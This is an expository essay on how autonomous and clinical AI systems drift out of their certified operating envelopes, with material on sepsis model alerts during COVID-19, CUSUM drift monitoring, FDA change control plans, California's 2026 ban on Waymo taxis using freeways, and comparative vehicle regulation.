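Fleet limits, stopping distances and lists of safe parking places describe a city as it was when the developer measured it, and the software does not change as the city does. *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems* (Fisher, Collins et al., 2018) points out that certification usually assumes a finite set of hazards that engineers can identify beforehand and that stays the same throughout the system's life. That assumption will probably stop being true for a taxi fleet that works on public streets for ten years.

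### How an approved envelope goes out of date

New vehicles, such as electric cargo bikes, are the easiest change to see. Streets also change. For example, a city might put café terraces in the parking bays that taxis use for emergency stops.

A changing climate affects how often the taxis reach their limits. Suppose a developer accepted a rain limit because records showed rain above that limit for only 20 hours a year. If such rain becomes three times as common, the taxis will have to fall back three times as often, although the developer assessed the fallback as a rare event.

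A new law, such as a ban on right turns on red, can change the correct behaviour overnight. Norms also change, often without announcement. If drivers gradually stop letting one another merge in turn, an autonomous taxi that waits for a gap will block the slip road.

People also adapt to the system. Drivers and pedestrians may start to cut in front of driverless taxis once they learn that the taxis always yield. Tests before launch cannot measure these habits, because people form them only through regular encounters with the taxis.

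### Changed inputs and changed answers

Let x be what a system measures and y the outcome it should predict or the response it should make. Drift can change P(x), the mix of cases the system encounters. It can also change P(y | x), the probability of each outcome given the same measurements, so that the old answer to a familiar case becomes wrong.

Suppose a hospital uses a model to predict which patients will die, and the hospital begins to admit more people from nursing homes. The model's inputs now include more frail 85-year-olds, but a frail 85-year-old faces the same risk as before. The model may still do worse overall if its training data included few such patients.

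*Developing medical imaging AI for emerging infectious diseases* (2022) describes how a model trained to predict COVID-19 deaths before there was a vaccine would dangerously overestimate the risk once most people were vaccinated. If hospital records showed who was vaccinated, the model would at least receive an unfamiliar input. Otherwise, the data on vaccinated patients would look just like the data on earlier patients, and the change would be visible only in how many survived.

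A hospital can detect changed inputs within days, but it must wait for outcomes to learn that the right answer has changed. A taxi company has the same difficulty when the rule for a flashing amber light changes.

Abeywickrama and colleagues note that drift can be sudden, gradual or recurring. Their example of gradual drift is a disabled child who needs different help from a mobility device as the child's skills develop. Winter is a recurring change for a self-driving taxi, and engineers who retrain its software every summer on recent data could erase what it had learned about ice.

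### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The first months of COVID-19 were a natural experiment in how a fixed program behaves when its surroundings change. Hundreds of American hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores each patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model is not an autonomous system, because it only advises staff. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) explains that its coefficients were fixed. Any change in its alerts therefore came from the patients and how hospitals treated and recorded them.

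In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) collected scores from four health systems between November 2019 and April 2020. They lined up the hospitals by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case and counted at most one alert per patient per day. The table gives daily averages for selected weeks.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients with an alert |
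|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks before the first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 1 week after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 weeks after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 weeks after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 weeks after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

From three weeks before the first case to three weeks after it, the number of patients fell by 35 per cent and the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. Hospitals had cancelled elective surgery, which removed many of the healthier patients. Even if none of the 3,525 missing patients would have triggered an alert, their absence would have raised the share of patients who triggered one only from 9 to 14 per cent. The rest of the increase came from 410 additional alerts a day.

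The share of patients with an alert began to rise before the total number of alerts did. One week after the first case, a hospital that counted only its alerts would have missed this rise because the number of patients was falling.

The University of Michigan switched off the model's alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses said there were too many. Wong and colleagues confirmed that alerts had risen but did not measure their accuracy, so it is unclear from their figures whether the hospital lost useful warnings. The extra alerts may have been correct, since many of the new patients were very ill. Even correct alerts could have been unhelpful, because hospitals had designed their response around bacterial sepsis, and COVID-19 is a viral disease.

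### Later studies of clinical models

The pandemic was a sudden shock. Studies disagree about how much damage slower change does. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* (2022) tested a sepsis model, trained on intensive-care patients from 2008 to 2010, on patients from 2017 to 2019. Per 100 patients, the model missed one more of the 11 who had sepsis and raised seven more false alarms among the 89 who did not.

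In Hong Kong, by contrast, old data remained useful. *Machine Learning-Driven Prediction of Intensive Care Units Mortality and Length of Stay* (2026) trained a separate model on each year from 2008 to 2017 and tested them all on patients from 2018. It measured accuracy by AUROC, the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who dies than to one who survives. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The model trained on 2008 data scored 0.85, and the one trained on 2017 data scored 0.88.

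That result is less reassuring for a system with a fixed alarm threshold, because AUROC depends only on how a model ranks patients. If better treatment halved every patient's risk, the ranking and the AUROC would stay the same, but each predicted risk would be double the true risk, and the system would raise far too many alarms.

*Episode- and Hospital-Level Modeling of Pan-Resistant Healthcare-Associated Infections* (2025) found a much steeper decline. A model that predicted drug-resistant infections scored 0.92 on data from 2020 to 2023 but only 0.59 on patients from 2024. Between those periods, the share of infections resistant to all the drugs fell from 76 to 38 per cent. The later group contained only 60 patients, so the size of the decline in the model's score is uncertain. But resistance can change faster than the signs that predict death in intensive care, so a model that predicts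 resistance may become outdated sooner.

In *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (2025) used records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals to simulate the use of a model that predicts death within two weeks. They trained the model on data from 2010 to 2018, then replayed 2019 and 2020 day by day. A monitor compared the model's outputs for the latest 14 days with its outputs for earlier patients, so it did not have to wait for patients' outcomes.

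The monitor's results would have been hard to predict. The monitor found no shift when two hospitals adopted a more sensitive blood test for heart damage, but it did find shifts at another hospital where doctors had changed how often they ordered two other blood tests. It missed the pandemic when the team pooled data from the whole period, but detected it in April 2020 with the 14-day window.

Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it on a fixed schedule or not updating it at all. But training for too long on new data made the model forget older patterns. The team also appears to have chosen its settings on the same period it used to measure the gain, so the gain in a real hospital would probably be smaller.

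In 2022, Epic released a second version of its sepsis model, which each hospital system can adjust using its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) followed 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The new version scored between 0.82 and 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one, and was better in all four systems. However, the threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases ranged from 14 to 37 on a 100-point scale, so a setting that worked in one system would have been badly wrong in another. In August 2025, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations were still using the original version.

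The 2026 study also shows how people can distort the evidence about a system as they adapt to it. The researchers counted a case as sepsis only if staff had taken a culture and given antibiotics. An alert may prompt staff to do both, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated measured accuracy, although the rate of recorded sepsis did not change significantly after hospitals introduced the new version.

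Retraining can build the effects of a model's own alerts into the model. Suppose an alert leads a nurse to treat an infection early, and the patient never develops sepsis. The record then shows a patient with alarming measurements and no sepsis. A model trained on many such records will learn to treat those measurements as harmless, and will stop raising the alerts that kept the patients well.

### Detecting a slow rise in incidents

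Nurses noticed the extra sepsis alerts because the number rose by almost half within weeks. A smaller rise can be hard to distinguish from random variation. Suppose a taxi fleet's weekly count of minor incidents follows a Poisson distribution with an average of 10, and a change in how people cycle raises the average to 12. A week with 14 incidents would be unremarkable under either average.

The simplest control chart raises an alarm in any week with 20 or more incidents. If the fleet averages 10 incidents a week, the chance of such a week is 0.35 per cent, or one false alarm in about 290 weeks. If the average rises to 12, the chance is 2.1 per cent, so the chart takes about 47 weeks to detect the rise. In that time, the fleet has about 94 more incidents than it would have had at the old rate.

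The chart is slow because it considers each week separately and ignores long runs of slightly bad weeks. A cumulative-sum test adds them up:

S(this week) = the larger of 0 and S(last week) + x − k

Here x is this week's count, and k is a reference value between the old average and the new one. For Poisson counts, the best value of k is (12 − 10) ÷ ln(12/10), or about 11. S starts at zero, and the test raises an alarm when S reaches a limit, h. If the first four weeks have 13, 12, 9 and 15 incidents, S goes to 2, 3, 1 and 5. At the old average, S tends to fall by about one a week and keeps returning to zero. At the new average, it tends to rise by about one a week.

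With h set at 19, the delay falls by almost two-thirds, and false alarms are slightly rarer than on the simple chart. The cumulative sum figures are approximate.

| | Alarm at 20 in one week | Cumulative sum (k = 11, h = 19) |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to a false alarm | 290 weeks | 330 weeks |
| Average delay if incidents rise to 12 a week | 47 weeks | 17 weeks |
| Average delay if incidents rise to 20 a week | 2 weeks | 3 weeks |

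The simple chart still detects a large jump a little faster. A developer could run both and accept a false alarm about every three years.

Either test can mislead if the amount of driving changes. A fleet that drives 20 per cent more miles will average 12 incidents instead of 10 at the same risk per mile, so engineers have to adjust the expected count for mileage. The tests also don't identify the cause of an increase. Someone still has to read the incident reports to find out, for instance, that most of the incidents involve cargo bikes.

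### Specifications that can change

Once engineers know what has changed, they may have to rewrite the envelope. Abeywickrama and colleagues list evolving specifications among the open challenges for autonomous systems. Requirements, surroundings and people's trust all change, and a change in trust may force a revision even when the system is safe. For example, passengers might refuse to ride in a taxi that passes lorries at a safe but frightening distance.

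They argue that engineers need better ways to compare the old specification with the new one. Software that compares texts line by line shows which words differ, but not how the change affects the system. Suppose a taxi takes four seconds to turn across a cycle lane and checks 30 metres of the lane first. A cyclist at 25 kilometres an hour covers 28 metres in that time, so the turn is safe. If engineers change the assumed speed from 25 to 35, only one digit differs, but the cyclist now covers 39 metres and the taxi can no longer make the turn safely. A useful comparison would find every manoeuvre that depends on the assumed speed.

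**Safety performance indicators** are measurements that show whether a claim in the safety case is still true. UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products that Koopman helped to write, gives each indicator a threshold and ties it to a claim. If the indicator crosses the threshold, the claim has failed and the developer has to repair the safety case, even if nobody has been hurt. A crash count reveals a false assumption only after that assumption has caused crashes.

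The claims and thresholds below are invented.

| Claim in the safety case | Indicator | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclists rarely exceed 25 km/h | Share of cyclists whom the taxis measure above that speed | 2% in a month |
| The map matches the streets | Differences between the map and the sensors | 1 in 1,000 miles |
| Rain seldom exceeds the limit | Hours above the limit in the past year | 25 hours |
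| Pedestrians seldom step out in front of a taxi | Hard braking for pedestrians away from crossings | 3 times in 1,000 miles |

The last indicator could detect people adapting to the taxis. None of the indicators would detect a new law, so the developer also needs someone to read proposed legislation. The indicators also depend on the taxis' sensors, so if the taxis fail to detect the fastest cyclists, the measured share will stay misleadingly low.

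Fisher and colleagues propose that the system check some of its own limits. Their design includes a "self model" of how each component should behave and a "safety model" of the bounds that the regulator certified. If a sensor that should report 20 times a second reports only 10 times, the system can infer a fault and act on it. Detecting a sensor that reports on time but gives false readings is harder. Fisher and colleagues expect the system only to recognise when it is leaving its certified bounds, not to certify itself again.

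**Expiry dates** cover assumptions that nobody can measure continuously. The developer gives each assumption a date after which it no longer counts as evidence unless someone has rechecked it. The interval between checks should depend on how fast the condition changes and how much margin remains. In the cycle-lane example, the turn is safe when cyclists ride at up to 27 kilometres an hour. If their usual top speed is 25 and rises by one kilometre an hour each year, the margin will last two years, so an annual review would be reasonable.

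Scheduled reviews are easy to enforce, but they can become a formality, and conditions can change suddenly between them. In the Toronto simulation, updates triggered by a detected shift worked better than regular ones. Scheduled reviews are therefore best used as a backup. *Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (2024) similarly recommends that hospitals combine preventive, preemptive, responsive and reactive maintenance, because each can offset limitations of the others.

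### Pre-approved updates for medical software

Revising a specification takes longer if a regulator has to approve every change. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets makers of medical devices submit a predetermined change control plan with their original application. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make the listed changes without a new application. According to FDA slides, the plan includes a description of the modifications, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their impact. FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the current guidance for devices that use AI. According to a summary by the law firm Ballard Spahr, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the changes must be specific and verifiable and must keep the device within its intended use. Any other change requires a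 new submission.

Most manufacturers were not yet using these plans in 2024. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted 168 such devices authorised that year, of which 28 (17 per cent) had a plan. More than half of the 28 were in radiology.

*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (2026) describes how Fibresolve, a device that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, was updated under one of these plans. The updated version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that the device identifies) and specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it clears). The developers tested the new version on patients whose data had not been used to train it, and checked that it was not worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

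These plans suit changes that a manufacturer can foresee, such as retraining on images from a new scanner. They would not have helped much in March 2020, because nobody could have written a protocol for the effects of an unknown virus. But a plan could have included a rule for switching the model off, so that the decision did not depend on how many nurses complained.

Generative AI makes changes harder to specify. In August, the FDA (2026) issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use it, and invited comments until 19 October. According to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale in return for stronger monitoring afterwards. Manufacturers might repeat the original tests at intervals and have clinicians review samples of the device's answers.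 The FDA's paper also raises the problem that many devices depend on another company's model, which that company may change on its own. The FDA has not yet adopted any of this as policy.

### What approval means when software keeps changing

Critics of continual updating object that regulators approve a particular system on particular evidence. *FDA-Regulated AI-Enabled Medical Devices With Pediatric Indications* (2026) notes that an algorithm which continues to learn could diverge from the version the FDA reviewed. This can happen even if every update passes its test. Suppose a plan allows any update that lowers sensitivity by no more than one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates, a device that began at 90 per cent could have fallen to 80 per cent without breaking the rule, and patients and doctors would still see the same name and approval.

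*Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2025) replies that the traditional process assumes a device stays the same throughout its life, which does not suit AI systems that change with new data. Under a plan, the regulator approves the permitted changes and the tests in advance. Locking the software does not preserve what the regulator approved either. The Epic model's coefficients were the same in April 2020 as in January, but hospitals were using it on different patients, and its alert rate had more than doubled.

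The reply works for gradual decline if each update must meet a fixed standard, as Fibresolve's did. Then the ten updates in the example could not lower sensitivity below the original target. But a fixed test can go out of date. If regulators tested an updated COVID-19 model on patients from before the vaccine, a version that correctly predicted fewer deaths would fail, and the outdated version would pass.

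A manufacturer needs two sets of test cases. The original cases check that an update has not damaged abilities that should stay the same, and recent cases check that the updated system fits current conditions. When the two conflict, the regulator should decide whether the old answer is still right. A developer of autonomous taxis would face the same conflict if a city changed its rules for flashing signals. The new software should fail the old test, and the developer should have to explain why before removing the test.

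## How regulators set, narrow and reopen an operating envelope

A regulator that loses confidence in an autonomous system can withdraw its approval, or keep the approval in place and narrow the operating envelope. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, narrowed Waymo's envelope on 11 November 2026 by barring the company's driverless taxis from every freeway in the state. The taxis could still use city streets.

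### From the first incursions to the state's order

Waymo began offering freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, and added Miami and Austin in 2026, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed with the federal National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), Waymo reported that its taxis in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its taxis responded to closures.

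On 18 May, seven Waymo taxis in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. The software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles. The new software recognised construction zones better and slowed the taxi when it might be in one.

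The federal crash data did not include the six incursions in Phoenix because none of them ended in a crash. A regulator who relied on that data would have had no warning.

According to the filing, freeway operations began to resume on 25 June. *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (Holt, 2026) reported the return on 29 July, so passengers may have returned to freeways later than the vehicles did.

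The software update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three taxis drove into a construction zone, which the DMV places on Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a taxi on Interstate 280 tried to pass Highway Patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*).

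On 6 November, Waymo changed its operating limits to reduce its taxis' exposure to closures. On 9 November, three more taxis drove into coned-off lanes, according to Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026). The DMV issued its order on 11 November. Waymo says none of the 11 incidents since 1 October caused a collision or an injury.

Waymo suspended freeway rides in its other markets on the day of the order, but continued testing with staff behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed two more recalls, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One concerned police officers directing traffic by hand, and the company had already updated the software to fix it. The other concerned closed freeway lanes, and as of 30 November the only remedy was to keep the taxis off freeways.

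Waymo's change of 6 November helps to explain why the state closed all freeways instead of only those with roadworks. A rule against entering construction zones works only if the taxi or its staff can locate the zones, and their ability to do so was in doubt. A ban on all freeways excludes thousands of miles that the taxis might have driven safely, but a taxi can follow it by checking its map.

### California's rules of April 2026

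California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* prohibits operating a vehicle in autonomous mode on public roads except as state law and the regulations permit. In ASAM's terms, this is a restrictive definition.

The developer defines the operating envelope, also called the operational design domain (ODD). California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires an applicant to identify its ODD, certify that its vehicles are designed to be incapable of driving themselves outside it, and name the conditions the vehicles cannot handle reliably. The applicant must also describe what a vehicle does when it is outside its ODD. For light vehicles, the state asks for a safety case and 50,000 miles of testing with a safety driver, followed by another 50,000 without one, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement,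 Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026).

A company needs approval before it widens the envelope. It must submit an amended application to add a road type or area, remove a listed restriction, change its hours, or raise the top speed by more than 15 miles an hour. Each amendment for a light vehicle requires an updated safety case and at least 25,000 test miles.

The list of changes that require an amendment does not include fleet size. A company could double its taxis in a city without an amendment, even though the larger fleet can overwhelm the same remote assistance staff in a blackout. The DMV can reduce a fleet after a problem, but this list does not require companies to get approval before expanding one.

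Two provisions deal with slow change. The developer must certify that it will update the software by the date any new traffic law takes effect and that it has a process for keeping its maps current. These would cover a ban on right turns or a street that becomes two-way, but not cyclists riding faster than they used to, because that changes neither the law nor the map.

The rules also let the DMV restrict a permit without suspending it. In 2023 the department suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, another taxi company, ending the company's driverless service in California. Under Section 228.22, the DMV can now instead reduce the number of vehicles, shrink the ODD, shorten operating hours, or require a person on board. It must normally give 30 days' notice, but it can act immediately if it finds an "imminent hazard".

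A company has five days to request a hearing on an immediate restriction. The DMV must hold the hearing within 21 days of the request, and the restriction stays in force in the meantime. The DMV's director, or an employee the director appoints, conducts the hearing, so the department reviews its own decision. This process is quick, but it gives a company less protection than an outside judge would.

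Section 228.22 does not define an imminent hazard by a number of incidents or a crash rate. That lets the DMV respond to dangers that nobody had listed, but companies cannot know in advance how many incursions the DMV will tolerate. The section governs permits for commercial service, but its sentence on immediate restrictions refers to vehicle "testing". A company might try to challenge an order on that ground, although section 228.24 separately allows immediate restrictions when commercial deployment is the hazard.

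In an emergency, the rules let officials narrow the envelope themselves. A fire chief, for example, can send an electronic message that closes an area to driverless cars, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The deadline applies only to the company's instruction, so the taxis may take much longer to leave. In a blackout like San Francisco's, they would also need a working mobile network to receive the instruction.

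The Teamsters, a transport workers' union, sued the DMV over the process it used to authorise driverless heavy trucks, and want the court to repeal the new regulations that allow them (Teamsters, 2026).

### A good average and an imminent hazard

Waymo's reported crash rates are far below those of human drivers. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* found in its own analysis of federal data that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling. The DMV nevertheless called Waymo's freeway driving an imminent hazard. Waymo's human benchmarks exclude freeways, but these findings would be compatible even if the benchmarks included them.

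Suppose human drivers have 20 serious crashes in 100 million miles. A taxi fleet drives the same distance and has one serious crash in ordinary conditions. It drives 10,000 of those miles inside closed construction zones, where it averages one serious crash every 20,000 miles. This adds half an expected crash, for a total of 1.5. Overall, the fleet has 92.5 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but its crash rate inside the zones is 250 times the human average.

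The overall figure barely changes because the taxis drive only one mile in 10,000 in these zones. If the regulator closed the zones to them, the expected number of crashes would fall by a third and the company would lose almost none of its business. A targeted restriction is most useful when a small part of the envelope contains a large part of the risk.

An average also doesn't show who is at risk. A passenger who rides in a taxi for a year benefits from its low crash rate on ordinary streets, while a road worker behind a row of cones gets little of that benefit and is exposed to the incursions. The DMV's statement mentions the workers and equipment in the closed lanes.

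According to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026), Waymo told reporters that the incidents were "largely isolated" and stressed that they injured nobody. But 11 incursions are too few to show that an incursion is safe. If each had a 24 per cent chance of ending in a collision, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none of the 11 did. This calculation also assumes that the incursions were independent, but several taxis may have entered the same closure.

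The DMV gave more weight to recurrence. It said the November incursion happened "despite prior restrictions and corrective actions", according to ABC Audio's *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). A regulator could reasonably accept the company's explanation and software update after the first incursions, but a repeat of the same failure gives it reason to doubt both the update and the process that approved it.

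### What evidence should reopen the freeways

To have the restriction lifted, Waymo must submit data describing how it has corrected the deficiencies, and the DMV must be satisfied. The department wants evidence that the taxis can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. A company must complete 25,000 test miles to add freeways to its permit for the first time. The rule on lifting a restriction specifies no test or mileage, which leaves unclear whether a company must complete any test miles to regain freeway access.

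Mileage would in any case be a poor measure. A taxi that enters a closed lane on average once every 100,000 freeway miles has a 78 per cent chance of driving 25,000 freeway miles without entering one.

Time without an incident has a similar weakness. Waymo's eight incidents occurred in the 37 days from 1 October to 6 November. Suppose its taxis returned to the freeways and drove as much as before, with an update that had no effect on the incident rate. If incidents were independent, there would be about a 5 per cent chance of none in the first 14 days. Two weeks without an incident would therefore be reasonable evidence that the update had some effect. Showing by the same standard that it had cut the rate by 90 per cent would take 139 days without an incident.

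Even these figures are too low if incidents come in groups. If the eight incursions involved only four separate closures, the effective sample size is four, and both periods double. The second period becomes about nine months of normal service, which the company cannot complete while the order is in force.

A better test would count the road closures a taxi drives past. By the rule of three, 3,000 closures without an incursion would show with 95 per cent confidence that the taxi enters fewer than one in 1,000. Fifty test cars with staff behind the wheel, each driving past two closures a night, would reach 3,000 in 30 nights. The test would have to count a failure whenever a staff member takes over to prevent an incursion. The closures would also have to vary, because driving past the same row of cones every night shows little about how a taxi would handle other closures.

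Police traffic breaks are too rare for this approach, so the company would have to stage them. The DMV could ask the Highway Patrol to choose the manoeuvres and keep them secret from the developer, which would make it harder to tune the software to the test.

The regulator should check whether a software update fixed the problem, not just whether the company installed it. In another recall, in late 2025, Waymo updated its software to stop its taxis from passing school buses with flashing red lights. NHTSA is now investigating whether the update failed, and most of the violations took place after Waymo said it had deployed the remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*.

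The DMV could also reopen the freeways in stages, since the rules let it restrict hours, areas and fleet size separately. It might first allow a few driverless taxis in daytime on stretches without planned closures. Each stage would provide evidence for the next and limit the harm if the update failed again. But a stage without roadworks would not test whether the taxis can handle them, so the company would still need the supervised drives past real closures.

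### Federal recalls

Unlike California's regulators, US federal agencies do not approve a driverless taxi's ODD before it carries passengers. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets federal standards and must report and correct any safety defect found later. NHTSA can also investigate and order a recall.

The remedy in a driverless taxi recall can be a change to the operating envelope rather than the traditional replacement of a part. In the flood recall, for example, NHTSA listed Waymo's tighter weather limits as an interim remedy, which put the change on the public record.

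Unlike a state order, a recall can apply to a whole national fleet, but it is slower. Waymo decided on its construction-zone recall 58 days after the first incursion in Phoenix, while California issued its order six days after the incursion near Burlingame. Waymo had already restricted freeway driving by the time it decided on the recall, so the recall mainly documented the problem and committed the company to a remedy.

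California lets the DMV immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall related to their driving software. Because the closed-lane recall appears to cover Waymo's entire fleet and has no final remedy, the DMV could in principle use this power to take every Waymo taxi in the state off city streets too. A company might therefore hesitate to declare a defect before it has a remedy. Federal law requires manufacturers to report safety defects, but they have some discretion in deciding when a series of incidents amounts to a defect.

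### The UN, British and EU rules

UN Regulation 157 was the first binding international rule for a system that takes over driving from a person. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road but must take over on request. The regulation limits the envelope to roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. It also set a speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour at first, but countries raised that limit to 130 in a 2022 amendment. Within those limits, the manufacturer declares the conditions in which its system works, and a national authority audits the evidence and tests the vehicle before approving it.

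Countries that apply the regulation recognise one another's approvals, so a manufacturer does not need a separate one in each. But changing the common limits takes negotiation and a vote, which is far too slow for a hazard that can recur within days. The UN forum responsible for vehicle rules had scheduled a vote for June 2026 on a much broader regulation covering automated driving systems in general. The draft relies less on fixed limits and more on a safety case, an audit of how the manufacturer manages safety, and monitoring after the vehicles enter service.

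In Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers authorise vehicles that can drive themselves safely and legally. Each authorisation specifies the places and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself, and ministers can vary, suspend or withdraw it. The Act also requires them to monitor how authorised vehicles perform and publish reports. The government planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027, with pilot passenger services from spring 2026.

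Under the Act, ministers must write safety principles aimed at making vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". This standard could apply to average safety, in which case a very low crash rate would satisfy it, or to each situation. A careful driver might make a mistake near roadworks but would not repeatedly drive between the cones, so on the second reading the incursions would count against a vehicle whatever its overall record. Ministers will have to choose between these readings when they write the principles and decide individual cases.

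Most duties in the EU's AI Act do not apply directly to cars, which have their own approval law, but the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The Act can apply directly to software that helps run traffic signals or an electricity grid if that software serves a safety function.

The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risk throughout the system's life. They must identify "known and reasonably foreseeable" risks, which excludes events that nobody could have foreseen. They must also evaluate risks that emerge from monitoring the system in use, so the Act addresses black swans after they first occur. These duties do not yet apply.

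| | Who writes the envelope | Who can narrow it, and how fast | Main evidence | Emergencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California | The developer, with state approval | The DMV, at once for an imminent hazard, otherwise usually after 30 days | Test miles and a safety case to widen it, data on corrections to reopen it | Officials can close an area, and the company must instruct its fleet within two minutes |
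| US federal recalls | The developer | The developer through a recall, or NHTSA after an investigation | Signs of a safety defect | The recall process has no separate procedure |
| UN Regulation 157 | The manufacturer, within common limits | National authorities for one approval, a vote for the common limits | Documents, an audit and tests | The vehicle must stop safely if the driver does not take over |
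| UK Act | Ministers, on the developer's application | Ministers, by varying or suspending an authorisation | Evidence that the vehicle meets the safety principles | Before issuing a permit for a passenger service, authorities consult the emergency services |
| EU AI Act | The provider, by stating the intended purpose | The provider, or national authorities that order a correction | Risk management records and data from use | Providers report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days |

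California's rules cover emergencies in the most detail, perhaps because the state has had the most driverless taxis. The UN's rules define the envelope most precisely but are the hardest to change. A regulator could combine these strengths by setting a few common limits internationally and leaving quick, temporary restrictions to local authorities. Companies would then face different restrictions in different cities, as they already do for weather and roadworks.

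### Kolt's case for regulating tail events

All these systems respond best to hazards that give some warning. Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, argues in *Algorithmic Black Swans* (2024) that regulators should also prepare for disasters that have given no warning yet. He writes about AI in general, and particularly about automated systems that could harm whole societies by manipulating information or destabilising political institutions.

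He begins with the harm of neglecting rare catastrophes, using the COVID-19 pandemic as his main example. A rare event can account for most of the expected harm. If ordinary accidents of one kind injure five people a year and a disaster injures 2,000 once a century, the disaster causes four times as much harm on average. But in most years the regulator would see only the ordinary accidents.

Kolt also argues that companies have too little incentive to prevent such disasters. Much of the harm would fall on people who are neither their customers nor their shareholders, so the companies would pay only part of the cost. They also can't lose more than they are worth. A company worth $1 billion that causes $20 billion of damage can lose only $1 billion, so it will tend to ignore the other $19 billion when deciding how much to spend on prevention.

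Kolt examines the laws and proposals of the time, including the White House's AI Bill of Rights and the EU's AI Act, and finds that they mainly address immediate risks. He concludes that regulators need "algorithmic preparedness" and sets out five principles for writing rules that anticipate large-scale harm. He does not want regulators to neglect present problems such as discrimination and privacy. His criticism applies less to the final version of the AI Act, which added duties for the most capable general-purpose models, including assessing systemic risks.

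The freeway case only partly supports his argument about incentives. Road workers and other drivers bore the danger, as he would expect, but Waymo also lost its freeway service across the country, including in states that had not ordered it to stop. The threat of regulation and bad publicity can evidently influence a company when the failures are small, repeated and on video. That threat would do less to prevent a disaster that no smaller failures preceded, because the penalty would come only after the harm.

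### The cost of precaution

Precaution can also injure people, because some passengers who switch from driverless taxis to cars with human drivers will crash. Suppose human drivers have one injury crash per million freeway miles, the taxis have half as many, and a ban moves 10 million miles a year to human drivers. The ban would cause five extra injury crashes a year, so it is worthwhile only if the incursions would have done more harm than that.

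Nobody can yet make this calculation for Waymo, because no one has published a comparison of its freeway driving with that of humans. In the example, a three-month ban leads to between one and two additional injury crashes, a modest harm to accept while finding out whether an update works. A ban that lasts for years because no one has specified what would end it could lead to many more. A regulator can therefore justify a quick restriction on fairly weak evidence if it also sets a review date and says what evidence it needs to lift the restriction.

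The calculation is much less certain for Kolt's larger disasters. When estimates of an event's probability differ by a factor of 1,000, almost any precaution can look worthwhile under one estimate and absurd under another. Companies can use this uncertainty to dismiss every unlikely risk, and regulators can use it to restrict whatever they dislike. Critics also worry that distant catastrophes draw attention away from ordinary failures, such as Autoware's collisions with pedestrians in clear weather.

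Regulators can write rules that reduce the harm from an event nobody has imagined, as long as the rules don't depend on identifying the event. A limit on fleet size reduces the harm from a blackout, a flood or a faulty software update. So does a requirement that officials can clear taxis from an area without explaining why. California can impose a fleet limit and already has the clearance requirement. Such rules are the part of Kolt's programme that regulators can most easily put into practice. They offer little protection against slow harm to a society's institutions, which may not be confined to an area that officials could clear.

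### Regulation that adapts

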